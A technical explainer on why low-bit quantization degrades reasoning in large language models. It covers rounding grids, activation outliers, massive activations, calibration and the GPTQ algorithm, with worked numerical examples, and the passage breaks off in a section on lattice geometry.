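# Why low-bit quantization damages reasoning in large language models, and how far rotation methods prevent it

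## What quantizing a language model means

A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers set during training. Running the model mostly means multiplying other numbers by them. Developers usually publish them in a 16-bit floating-point format, so a model with 32 billion of them takes up about 64 gigabytes. Quantization replaces each number with the nearest value on a much coarser grid, which needs only 8, 4 or 3 bits per number. This makes the model smaller and often faster, but it also introduces small errors into most of the numbers. Whether the model can still recall facts and work through a problem depends on how large the errors are and where they occur.

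The errors hardly matter at 8 bits. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models from early 2025, which write out a long step-by-step text (a reasoning trace) before they answer. With the best method tested, the 8-bit versions lost less than one point of average accuracy at every model size. Cutting only the stored numbers to 3 bits lowered the average accuracy of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, by more than 10 points, and that of the 32-billion-parameter model by about 3.

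### The numbers inside a layer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a stack of similar layers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and inside the model each token is a row of numbers: 4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. Stack the rows for all the tokens into a matrix X and multiply it by a matrix W of stored numbers:

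$$Y = XW$$

*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) counts seven such multiplications in a standard layer. Three produce the queries, keys and values for attention, the step that brings information from earlier tokens into each token's row, and a fourth mixes attention's output. The other three form a feed-forward block, which widens each token's row, filters it and narrows it. In Llama-3-8B, the feed-forward block's three matrices hold about 81% of the layer's stored numbers.

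The entries of W are the weights. They stay the same for every input, so an engineer can study and quantize them once, before the model runs. The entries of X are activations, which the model computes afresh for each token, so they can only be quantized while the model runs. The key-value cache stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. Llama-3-8B stores 2,048 key and value numbers per token in every layer. With long texts or many simultaneous users, the cache can take up more memory than the weights.

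Researchers write the bit widths in shorthand. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. W4A4 means 4 bits for both, and W4A4KV4 adds a 4-bit key-value cache.

### Rounding to a grid

The simplest grid has evenly spaced points and is symmetric around zero. For a group of values x and a width of b bits, the quantizer computes

$$s = \frac{\max_i |x_i|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad q_i = \mathrm{round}(x_i/s), \qquad \hat{x}_i = s\,q_i$$

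Here s is the scale, the distance between neighbouring grid points. The computer stores the small integers q and one copy of s, and recovers the approximate values by multiplying each integer by s.

Quantizing the weights 0.7, −0.4 and 0.2 introduces no error at 4 bits, but it does at 3 bits. At 4 bits the largest integer is 7, so the scale is 0.7/7 = 0.1, and the weights become the integers 7, −4 and 2, which convert back exactly. At 3 bits the largest integer is 3, so the scale grows to 0.7/3, or about 0.233. Dividing the weights by this scale gives 3, −1.71 and 0.86, which round to 3, −2 and 1. These convert back to 0.7, −0.47 and 0.23. If each weight multiplies an activation of 1, the sum is 0.47 instead of 0.5. Any weight smaller in magnitude than half the scale, here about 0.117, would round to zero.

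A symmetric grid wastes points when the values lean to one side: if they are all positive, half of it goes unused. An asymmetric quantizer stretches the grid from the smallest value to the largest and records an integer offset z, the zero-point:

$$s = \frac{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}{2^b-1}, \qquad q_i = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(x_i/s)+z,\ 0,\ 2^b-1\big), \qquad \hat{x}_i = s\,(q_i - z)$$

On the same three weights at 3 bits, this gives a finer step, 1.1/7 or about 0.157, but a worse result of 0.63, −0.47 and 0.16. The symmetric grid always represents the value of largest magnitude exactly, which matters a lot when there are only three values. For a hundred weights with a lopsided distribution, the finer step usually gives a smaller error.

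Both versions are forms of round-to-nearest, the simplest method, which only moves each value to its closest grid point. A common refinement sets the scale slightly below what the largest value requires. This clips the largest values to the end of the grid and gives the rest a finer step.

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard estimate of how rounding error grows as bits are removed. It treats the error as uniform across one step of width s, so the variance is s²/12 and each lost bit roughly quadruples it. At very low bit widths, the error on a symmetric grid grows faster than that. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the step by 7/3 and the variance by about 5.4. Going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies the step by 18, but the 8-bit step is so small that it leaves a lot of room for the increase.

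### Sharing a scale

Storing a full-precision scale for every value would cancel the memory savings, so many values share one. A scale can cover a whole matrix, one row, one token's activations, or a short run of consecutive weights, whose length is called the group size. Liu and colleagues used groups of 128 for weight-only quantization. The older formats in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, use blocks of 32.

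With smaller groups, each scale fits its weights better, but the scales take more storage. One 16-bit scale per 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit to each weight, and one per 32 adds half a bit, so a "4-bit" model may take 4.5 bits per weight. The most compressed "3-bit" format in Kurt's comparison takes about 3.44. The hardware formats MXFP4 and NVFP4, which use 4-bit floating-point values in blocks of 32 and 16, take roughly 4.25 and 4.5 bits per weight by Jokar's count.

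The scale depends on the largest value in the group, so a single extreme value, called an outlier, makes the grid coarser for all the others. Much of the research on low-bit quantization is about this problem.

### Calibration and training

Round-to-nearest needs only the weights. More sophisticated methods first run a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model to measure the activations that reach each layer, then tune the quantizer to them. The sample usually consists of random passages of the same length. *On the Importance of a Multi-Scale Calibration for Quantization* (2026) questions the use of a single length, because input length changes the activations and therefore the estimate of which weights matter. Mixing lengths improved low-bit accuracy on Qwen3, Gemma3 and LLaMA3 models.

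All of this is post-training quantization, which is applied to a finished model with little or no further training. The alternative is quantization-aware training, which Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*. The training program keeps a full-precision master copy of the weights, rounds them to the low-bit grid on each forward pass, measures the model's error with the rounded weights, and corrects the master copy. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would make the we
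ights' gradients zero too, so the backward pass treats rounding as if it changed nothing. Although this approximation is crude and the method requires a training run, it often recovers accuracy that post-training methods lose.

Large developers increasingly build quantization into training. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models this way, with over 90% of the parameters in 4 bits. Moonshot AI did the same for Kimi K2 Thinking, but Jokar points out that both companies kept some parts, including the attention weights, out of the 4-bit format. Someone who downloads an ordinary 16-bit model and wants it smaller can usually only quantize it after training.

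### What fewer bits buy

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill, and then writes its output one token at a time, which is called decoding. The chip has to fetch all the weights from memory again for every token it decodes, so decoding speed depends mostly on how many bytes the chip must move. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) calculates that an Nvidia L4, which reads at most 300 gigabytes a second, needs about 51 milliseconds per token to read 15.23 gigabytes of weights, however fast the arithmetic is.

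Weight-only quantization such as W4A16 reduces this memory traffic, in principle by a factor of four. On that card, one software implementation ran 3.59 times as fast as the 16-bit model, but another ran only 1.38 times as fast. The chip must still convert the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, and *StreamDQ* (2026) describes how the chip's fast matrix units sit idle while slower general-purpose units finish the conversion.

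Prefill gains much less, because one fetch of the weights serves every token in the prompt, so arithmetic limits the speed. On the processor Kurt used, the smallest 3-bit format raised text generation from 2.83 to 9.91 tokens a second but lowered prompt processing from about 80 to 57. As *GRINQH* (2026) argues, low precision during prefill therefore adds error for little benefit. Keeping a second, high-precision copy of the weights for prefill would avoid this error, but *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) observes that the copy would use up the memory that quantization saved. The same paper explains that the cache also needs attention because a server can share one fetch of the weights among many users, but each user has a separate cache.

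When the activations are also quantized to 4 bits, as in W4A4, both numbers in each multiplication have 4 bits, and recent chips can multiply them directly. Huang and colleagues, writing for Nvidia, put the maximum throughput at four times that of 16-bit multiplication. That speed is the reason to attempt W4A4, even though activations are much harder to round than weights.

Quantization also saves memory. A 32-billion-parameter model needs 64 gigabytes at 16 bits, 16 at 4 bits and 12 at 3 bits. Real low-bit models take more, because they also store scales and keep some parts at 16 bits. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, measured its Qwen2.5-32B at 61.58 gigabytes in 16-bit form and just under 19 in two 4-bit versions. (The first figure is below 64 presumably because the tool counts a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes.) Liu and colleagues put 3-bit models of this size at about 14.5. Going from 16 bits to 4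 saves more than 40 gigabytes, and going from 4 to 3 saves perhaps another 4. Accuracy losses also become serious at 3 bits, so going that low makes sense mainly when the hardware can't hold a 4-bit model.

### What the tests measure

The cheapest check on a quantized model is perplexity. Give the model ordinary text, record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next, average the negative logarithms, and take the exponential:

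$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 7 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity ranks quantizers well but understates how much accuracy they lose. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, quantized the activations of four models to 4 bits after treating the outliers. In 33 of 34 comparisons between settings of the same model, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more accuracy on questions the model had to answer from memory. But where perplexity rose by 6 to 16%, that accuracy fell by 10 to 23%, and the lost facts were mostly rare ones. Ordinary text consists largely of common patterns, so a model can forget many obscure facts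 before its perplexity rises much.

Benchmarks measure abilities more directly, and here the vocabulary causes trouble. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs*, list PIQA, HellaSwag, MMLU and GSM8K together under "reasoning accuracy". These tests ask for very different things. Kurt ran three of them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 16 bits and in the smallest 3-bit format:

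| What the test covers | Examples | What the model has to do | 16 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday common sense | HellaSwag, PIQA | Rate the sensible option as more probable than the others | 72.51 (HellaSwag) | 71.87 |
| Factual knowledge | MMLU, TriviaQA | Pick or recall the right fact | 63.50 (MMLU) | 59.31 |
| Multi-step problems | GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench | Work through several steps to an answer | 77.63 (GSM8K) | 68.31 |

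Quantizing this model to 3 bits barely lowered its score on HellaSwag but lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by more than nine points. Testing it only on HellaSwag would miss that loss. Some of Kurt's 5-bit versions scored a point or so above the original on GSM8K, so differences of that size are probably noise, but a nine-point loss is too large to be noise.

The gap makes sense given how the tests work. On HellaSwag, the testing program compares the probabilities the model gives to a few ready-made endings. The model writes nothing, and a small error rarely changes which ending is most probable. The harder tests, which are MATH-500 and AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming), require written solutions in which each step builds on the ones before. If each of 50 steps had a 99% chance of being right and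 no mistakes were corrected, only about 60% of solutions would be right. Models do catch some of their own mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the loss, but long solutions still leave many chances for error. Liu and colleagues recorded traces of more than 10,000 tokens on AIME.

A claim that reasoning "survives" at some bit width means little unless one knows which tests it rests on and what a broken model would score on them. Zhao and colleagues quantized the original LLaMA-7B to 2 bits with one method and got a perplexity of about 270,000, which indicates gibberish. Its average accuracy was still 22%, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions. When one 4-bit cache method failed on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 45% to zero on AIME and from 91% to under 1% on GSM8K. The model still scored 29% on GPQA-Diamond,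 where guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

Small test sets also make score differences hard to interpret. In the same study, W4A4KV4 lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 4.17 points on AIME but did not lower it on GSM8K. This fits the study's conclusion that quantization does more damage on harder problems, but the AIME drop amounts to only five of the 120 problems in the test set.

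## Finding activation outliers before choosing a bit width

The weights 0.7, −0.4 and 0.2 fit exactly on a 4-bit grid with a step of 0.1. Suppose the three numbers are activations instead, and a fourth value, 7, shares their scale. The step grows to 7/7 = 1, so 7 is still exact, but 0.7, −0.4 and 0.2 round to 1, 0 and 0. The squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.29, about 42% of the sum of the three small values' squares, 0.69. At 8 bits the step would be 7/127, about 0.055, and the squared error would be below 0.001. Because the same outlier can cause a large error at 4 bits and a negligible one at 8, anyone planning to quantize activations should look for outliers before choosing a bit width.

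### The crest factor

Jokar measures the problem with the crest factor, which is the largest absolute value in a group of G values divided by the group's root mean square:

$$\mathrm{CF} = \frac{\max_i |x_i|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} x_i^2}}$$

The crest factor of a group of G values runs from 1, when all the values have the same size, to √G, when all but one are zero. The three small values have a crest factor of 1.46. Adding the 7 raises it to 1.99, just under the limit of 2 for a group of four. Larger groups can have much higher crest factors. A single 7 among 127 values as small as those three gives about 9.

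The crest factor translates directly into bits. Dividing the rounding noise, about s²/12 per value, by the group's mean square and filling in the symmetric grid's step for s gives

$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{signal}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{CF}^2}{12\,(2^{b-1}-1)^2}$$

Doubling the crest factor quadruples this ratio. Adding one bit roughly doubles the number of steps, which brings the ratio back down, so each doubling of the crest factor uses up about one bit of precision. An outlier that raises the crest factor eightfold uses up about three bits, which is too many for a 4-bit grid to lose. The harm to the ordinary values is even greater than this ratio reflects, because the "signal" includes the outlier's own energy.

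Clipping the grid at 0.7 makes the three small values exact again, but it also turns the 7 into 0.7, for a squared error of 39.69. Clipping at 6 gives 1.22, which is still worse than the original 0.29. In a group with many more small values, the finer step can offset the squared error that clipping adds to the outlier. But clipping only helps if the model works well without the outlier, and experiments show that it usually doesn't. Jokar notes that engineers therefore clip mainly after a rotation or a similar step has spread the outlier's energy over many values.

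### Channel outliers

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, encountered outliers while trying to run large models with 8-bit weights and activations. With one scale per matrix, 8-bit rounding raised the perplexity of a 6.7-billion-parameter model from 13.30 to 14.59 and that of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08, which made the larger model worse than the smaller one.

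The cause was a handful of channels, or columns of the activation matrix X, each holding one position from every token's row. In the large models, these channels held values up to 20 times those of the others for most tokens. Dettmers and colleagues counted a channel as an outlier if its values reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected tokens from 35% to 75%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model produced about 150,000 outlier values while reading 2,048 tokens, all in six channels. The increase looked sudden when plotted against model size but smooth when plotted against perplexity, so outliers seem to be linked to a model's quality as well as its size.

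In the experiment, setting these channels to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, although there were never more than seven of them, and this is the main reason not to clip them. Setting seven random channels to zero raised perplexity by 0.1%.

Giving each channel its own scale would isolate the outliers, but each output is a sum over channels, and the chip can do that sum in integers only if every term shares the same scale. A scale for a whole token meets this condition because the chip can apply it once at the end, whereas scales that differ between channels can't be moved outside the sum. (SmoothQuant, a later method, avoids this problem by moving each channel's factor into the weights.) Dettmers and colleagues instead multiplied the outlier channels separately at 16 bits and everything else at 8, which brought the 13-billion-parameter model back to 12.45. According to Jokar, this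 didn't become the usual approach at 4 bits because the separate path breaks up the single uniform multiplication that makes low-bit hardware fast.

### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described rare values, far larger than the rest, in the residual stream, the running total for each token to which every layer adds its output. In LLaMA-2-7B (2023), the largest value was 2,622 and the median about 0.2. At most four values in a text were this extreme. They occurred only in the same two channels, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed almost constant until layer 30. In the 70-billion-parameter version, some values exceeded 15,000.

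Massive activations are distinct from channel outliers. Sun and colleagues applied the LLM.int8() criteria to LLaMA-2-7B and found ten outlier channels, but neither of the two channels with massive activations was among them.

Setting the four values to zero in one layer made perplexity too large to compute and reduced average accuracy on five simple tests from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their averages over 100 other texts left perplexity unchanged at 5.47. The model needs these values, but they contain no information about the text, so they work like built-in constants.

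*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) traces where activation outliers arise. In a Llama model's feed-forward block, the gate and up matrices each widen the input. The block multiplies their outputs element by element, and the down-projection matrix narrows the product. In the second layer of LLaMA-3.2-3B, the largest value in the gate output was 13.67 and the largest in the up output was −36.5. Neither is unusually large, but they were evidently in the same position, because the product contained a value of −499. The down-projection turned this into values of 328 and −303, which the residual stream carried to later layers.

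The input to the down-projection is therefore a real instance of the four-value example. If the whole matrix shared one 4-bit scale, the step would be 499/7, or about 71. The second-largest value, −37, would round to −71, and the rest, which are no larger than about 5, would round to zero.

Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025), in *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*, recorded the inputs to the matrices in all 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B. Massive activations appeared almost only at the inputs to down-projections, with values above 1,000 in the second and second-to-last layers. Channel outliers appeared mainly at the inputs to the attention matrices and the gate and up projections. Much of this difference arises because the model normalizes the inputs to attention and to the feed-forward block, but not the input to the down-projection. Normalization divides each token's row by its root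 mean square, so no value in a row of 4,096 can exceed √4096 = 64 until a learned factor rescales it.

When Raman and colleagues set the massive values to zero in the gated product, before the down-projection, LLaMA-2-13B's perplexity rose only from 4.355 to 4.371. This also removed the massive values from the later layers, which is hard to explain given the collapse that Sun and colleagues saw. Raman and colleagues also report two different starting perplexities for LLaMA-3.2-3B on WikiText, 5.57 and 7.83. Until someone reconciles the experiments, it is safer to assume that a model needs its massive activations.

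### Finding both in one calibration pass

Running the model once on a small text sample is enough to find both kinds of outlier. In software such as PyTorch, an engineer can attach a hook, a short function that reads the numbers entering a matrix without changing them. Czakó and colleagues used a single passage of 128 tokens. A larger and more varied sample is safer, since some models have massive activations only at particular words.

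At each matrix input, the hook should record the largest value for every token and every channel, the median, and the share of tokens for which each channel is large. That share distinguishes channels that are large for most tokens from outliers that appear in only a few tokens.

| | Channel outlier | Massive activation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens affected | Most of them | A few, usually including the first |
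| Size | Up to about 20 times other channels | Above 100, often in the thousands |
| Main place in the layer | Inputs to attention, gate and up | Input to the down-projection |
| Published test | At least 6 in 25% of layers and for 6% of tokens (Dettmers and colleagues) | Above 100 and about 1,000 times the median (Sun and colleagues) |

The threshold of 6 came from 2022 models, and a fixed number won't suit every model. Raman and colleagues use a relative test, which counts a channel as an outlier if its mean is more than four standard deviations above the matrix average and its values vary little. They remove the massive activations first because a single value in the thousands distorts the averages.

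Czakó and colleagues also tried to predict quantization error. They computed the overall magnitude of each channel and used the standard deviation of these magnitudes to measure how hard a matrix is to quantize. After they excluded four extreme matrices, the square of this measure had a correlation of over 0.97 with the error from rounding weights and activations to 4 bits. Three of the four were down-projections. Two of those contained massive activations, which increase the error for only a few tokens, so the measure overstated the total error. The measure therefore works well for channel outliers but poorly for massive activations. The study covered only one model and did not measure perplexity or accuracy.

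### Where outliers come from

One explanation for activation outliers starts with attention. An attention head assigns a weight to each token it can see, and the softmax function forces these weights to add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. In that case, the head can learn to put nearly all the weight on a token with little content, usually the first, that adds almost nothing to the head's output. Such a token is called an attention sink. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, credit Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) with linking this behavior to outliers.

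Sun and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head to receive unused attention. The massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as before. Adding a special token at the start of the text instead didn't remove the massive activations.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, added 1 to the softmax denominator, which allows the attention weights to sum to less than 1. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, the change reduced the share of cases in which the first token received the most attention from 53% to 2%. The largest activations fell from about 7,000 to 1,100 at the first token, but only from about 1,010 to 970 at other tokens. Idle heads may explain most of the spike at the first token, but they don't explain large values throughout the text.

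A second explanation is normalization, which divides a row by its root mean square, so one huge value shrinks all the others. In the four-value example, 0.7 becomes 1.46 without the 7 and 0.20 with it. A model can therefore use an outlier to control the scale of the rest of the row. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that both kinds of outlier work this way. Removing normalization reduced the persistent channel outliers but made training less stable and the models worse.

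Raman and colleagues trace the problem to the second half of the normalization step, where the model multiplies each channel by a learned factor. This multiplication added new outlier channels, while the division before it added none. The most extreme factors matter to the model's performance, since replacing them with the average raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's perplexity from 7.83 to 11.42. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen factors raised it only to 7.91.

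Kaul and colleagues blame the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training. Adam, the usual choice, adjusts the size of each weight's update using the history of that weight's own gradients. This treats the individual channels as special directions, and a few can run away from the rest. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) doesn't do this. To test the idea, Kaul and colleagues built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients at random before Adam processes them and then rotates the updates back. They measured outliers by kurtosis, a statistic that is about 3 for a bell curve and grows with extreme values. All the models in this comparison have 130 million parameters:

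| Softmax | Learned factor in normalization | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified | One for all channels | Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| Modified | One for all channels | SGD with momentum, 8 times as long | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Modified | One for all channels | OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| Standard | One for all channels | OrthoAdam | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| Modified | One per channel | OrthoAdam | 380.9 | 26.7 |

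The table supports the optimizer explanation, but its last two rows show that the other two causes also contribute, at least in small models. Even with OrthoAdam, the outliers returned when the model went back to either the standard softmax or separate factors for each channel.

### Training without outliers

Kaul and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 model using OrthoAdam, the modified softmax and a single normalization factor. Rounding its weights to 4 bits raised its perplexity from 13.3 to 13.6, while the standard version's perplexity rose from 13.4 to 3,578. But the quantizer they used was unusually crude. At 4 bits, it drove the perplexity of the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B above two million, whereas Kurt's 3-bit version of the instruction-tuned model still solved 68% of GSM8K. With a better quantizer, the gap between the two GPT-2 models would probably be much smaller.

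*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* keeps normalization but adds a gate, a design called GatedNorm. The resulting models had fewer outliers and degraded less when quantized. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) examines another new design, in which models also apply attention to the outputs of earlier layers, and argues that the additional normalization can amplify outliers.

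Less drastic changes may help too. In *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024) describe how the company Cohere limited outliers with stronger weight decay, less dropout, gradient clipping and the bfloat16 number format, which covers a much wider range than the older FP16. They suspect that FP16 caused most of the trouble in OPT, the 2022 Meta model family that much of the early research relied on. However, Kaul and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that ruled out numerical precision as the cause of outliers.

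### Whether newer models still have them

Paglieri and colleagues concluded that outliers matter less in newer models. They compared OPT-6.7B with five newer models: Llama-1, Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral 7B and Command-R 35B. Rounding weights and activations to 8 bits in the simplest way hurt only OPT. Using 4-bit weights also did little harm to the newer models, even when the calibration data was random punctuation.

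None of these tests used 4-bit activations, and a model can have serious outliers and still pass at 8 bits. Paglieri and colleagues expected OPT to do worse at lower activation bit widths.

Chen and colleagues ran about 19.5 million tokens through 27 models from eight recent families and recorded the largest activations. Of the 24 models in the main comparison, 20 still met the criterion for massive activations. Most Qwen3.5 models peaked in the hundreds, while Gemma3-27B reached 696,320. Larger models within a family usually had higher peaks, but the family mattered more than the size. Two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, peaked 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size, but with only two pairs to compare, differences in training could explain the gap.

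Raw peaks are easy to misread because the quantization scale adapts to them. Multiplying every activation by 1,000 would not change the relative rounding error. Gemma3-27B's peak is over 250 times LLaMA-2-7B's, but its typical values are larger too. The peak is roughly 22,000 times the median in Gemma3-27B and 13,000 times the median in LLaMA-2-7B, though the two papers compute the median slightly differently.

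Where activations are measured also matters. In 22 of the 24 models, the highest value was in the residual stream, which the model normalizes before most of the quantized multiplications. Chen and colleagues did not record the input to the down-projection, where massive activations do the most direct harm.

They tested whether high peaks lead to rounding errors in eight models, using 8-bit activations and one scale for each whole layer. Qwen3.5-0.8B, with a peak of only 122, had a signal-to-noise ratio of 29 decibels, so the signal was about 800 times as strong as the noise. Most models with higher peaks had ratios of 10 to 14 decibels, or a factor of 10 to 25. But two other Qwen3.5 models with low peaks had much lower ratios than the 0.8B model, so a low peak alone doesn't make a model easy to quantize. Clipping the top 0.1% of values left the noise almost as strong as the signal, partly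 because the clipped values held so much of the signal's energy.

The two studies are compatible, since newer models can tolerate 8-bit activations even though most of them still have massive activations. For W4A16, the main concern is the weights. A model's age and published peak activation are not enough to judge whether it suits W4A4. That requires measuring the crest factor at the input to every matrix and checking each down-projection separately.

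## Rounding weights by their effect on the output: the Hessian and GPTQ

Outliers make the grid coarser, so rounding errors get larger. The harm an error does also depends on which weight it is in, because the layer multiplies each weight, including its error, by an activation. An error of 0.1 matters a great deal in a weight that is usually multiplied by activations of 20, and hardly at all in one multiplied by activations near zero. Errors in different weights can also cancel or add up in the layer's output. Round-to-nearest ignores both the activations and the errors in other weights.

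### The layer objective

Let w be the weights that produce one output of a layer, ŵ the rounded weights, and δ = ŵ − w the rounding error. For small errors, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in the model's loss L, the quantity that training minimized:

$$L(w+\delta)-L(w) \approx g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_L\,\delta$$

Here g is the gradient and H_L is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Training has pushed the gradient close to zero, so the second term matters most. But the full Hessian of an 8-billion-parameter model would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute. Most methods therefore quantize one layer at a time and measure the damage at that layer's output. If X holds the activations that enter the layer when the model reads the calibration text, the squared output error is

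$$\|X\hat w - Xw\|^2 = \|X\delta\|^2 = \delta^\top (X^\top X)\,\delta$$

This expression is exactly quadratic in δ, and its Hessian is 2XᵀX. The factor of 2 doesn't change which rounding is best, so H will mean XᵀX, or XᵀX divided by the number of tokens where an average is easier to read. All the outputs of a layer receive the same activations, so they share the same H. Summing their errors gives tr(ΔWᵀ H ΔW), or tr(ΔW H ΔWᵀ) in papers that store the weights with one output per row.

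For two weights the objective is

$$H_{11}\delta_1^2 + H_{22}\delta_2^2 + 2H_{12}\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

The diagonal entries are the mean squares of the two channels' activations. If an outlier channel's activations are 20 times as large as its neighbours', its diagonal entry is 400 times as large, so the same rounding error in its weights adds 400 times as much to the squared output error. A massive activation can greatly increase a diagonal entry even if it occurs at only one token. The value of −499 in LLaMA-3.2-3B adds about 122 to its channel's mean square if it occurs once in 2,048 tokens, whereas a channel whose values never exceed 5 in magnitude has a mean square of at most 25. Activation outliers therefore matter even in W4A16, which quantizes only the weights.

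The off-diagonal entry is large when two channels rise and fall together. Suppose H₁₁ = H₂₂ = 1 and H₁₂ = 0.9. Errors of 0.1 in both weights produce an output error of 0.038, but errors of 0.1 and −0.1 produce only 0.002, because they nearly cancel. A quantizer can exploit this by rounding one weight down and the weight of a correlated channel up.

### GPTQ step by step

Finding the best combination of roundings is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently for thousands of weights. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, introduced a method that finds a good combination in one pass. (Some papers call it OPTQ.) It goes back to Optimal Brain Surgeon, a 1993 technique for deleting weights from small networks and adjusting the others to make up for the loss. For each layer, GPTQ works as follows:

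1. Run the calibration text through the model as far as this layer and compute H. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web pages.
2. Round all the weights that multiply the first input channel. In the layout with one output per row, these form a column of the weight matrix.
3. Adjust the columns not yet rounded to compensate. If rounding changed a weight in column j by e, the weight for the same output in column k changes by

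$$\Delta w_k = \frac{[H^{-1}]_{kj}}{[H^{-1}]_{jj}}\; e$$

4. Remove column j from the problem, update the inverse Hessian, and round the next column, starting from its adjusted values.

The formula in step 3 gives the smallest possible value of δᵀHδ for the remaining weights, given the fixed error in column j.

Round-to-nearest on a grid of whole numbers turns weights of (0.4, 0.4) into (0, 0). Both errors are −0.4, so with the matrix from before, the loss is 0.16 + 0.16 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.608.

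GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0, an error of −0.4. The inverse Hessian is

$$H^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the ratio in step 3 is −0.9. The second weight therefore rises by 0.36 to 0.76, which rounds to 1. The result is (0, 1), with errors of −0.4 and 0.6 and a loss of 0.16 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.088. The second weight is now further from its original value than under round-to-nearest, but the loss is about a seventh as large.

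GPTQ's direct predecessor, Optimal Brain Quantization, chose the order in which to quantize weights separately for each output, so each output needed its own series of inverse Hessians. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order usually did almost as well in large layers. GPTQ therefore uses the same order for every output, which lets all outputs share one inverse Hessian. To use the GPU more fully, it also processes columns in blocks of 128 and updates the columns outside a block only when that block is finished.

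The thousands of successive updates to the inverse in step 4 accumulate small numerical errors. In models above a few billion parameters, these errors almost certainly corrupted at least a few layers, where the adjustments pushed weights in the wrong direction. Frantar and colleagues avoid the updates by factoring the inverse once with a Cholesky decomposition, H⁻¹ = LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal. The ratio needed at step j is L_kj/L_jj. In the example, L₁₁ is 2.29 and L₂₁ is −2.06, which again gives −0.9.

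The inverse of H may not exist if a channel is zero throughout the calibration text or exactly copies another. GPTQ therefore uses damping, which adds a small constant, 1% of the average diagonal entry, to every diagonal entry of H. In the example, this lowers the adjusted weight only from 0.76 to about 0.756. Very heavy damping would make the off-diagonal entries negligible by comparison, and GPTQ would then reduce to round-to-nearest.

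On OPT-175B, a 2022 model, 3-bit GPTQ raised perplexity from 8.34 to 8.68, while round-to-nearest on the same grid raised it to about 7,300. Quantizing the model with GPTQ took about four hours on one graphics card.

### GPTQ as a search for the nearest lattice point

GPTQ rounds each weight once and never revises it, so it isn't obvious why it works well. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) connects it to an older problem in geometry. Each input channel's activations, multiplied by the grid step, form a vector. Every choice of integer weights gives a sum of integer multiples of these vectors, and the possible sums form a regular pattern of points called a lattice. The original output Xw usually lies between these points, and the best quantization gives the lattice point nearest to it.

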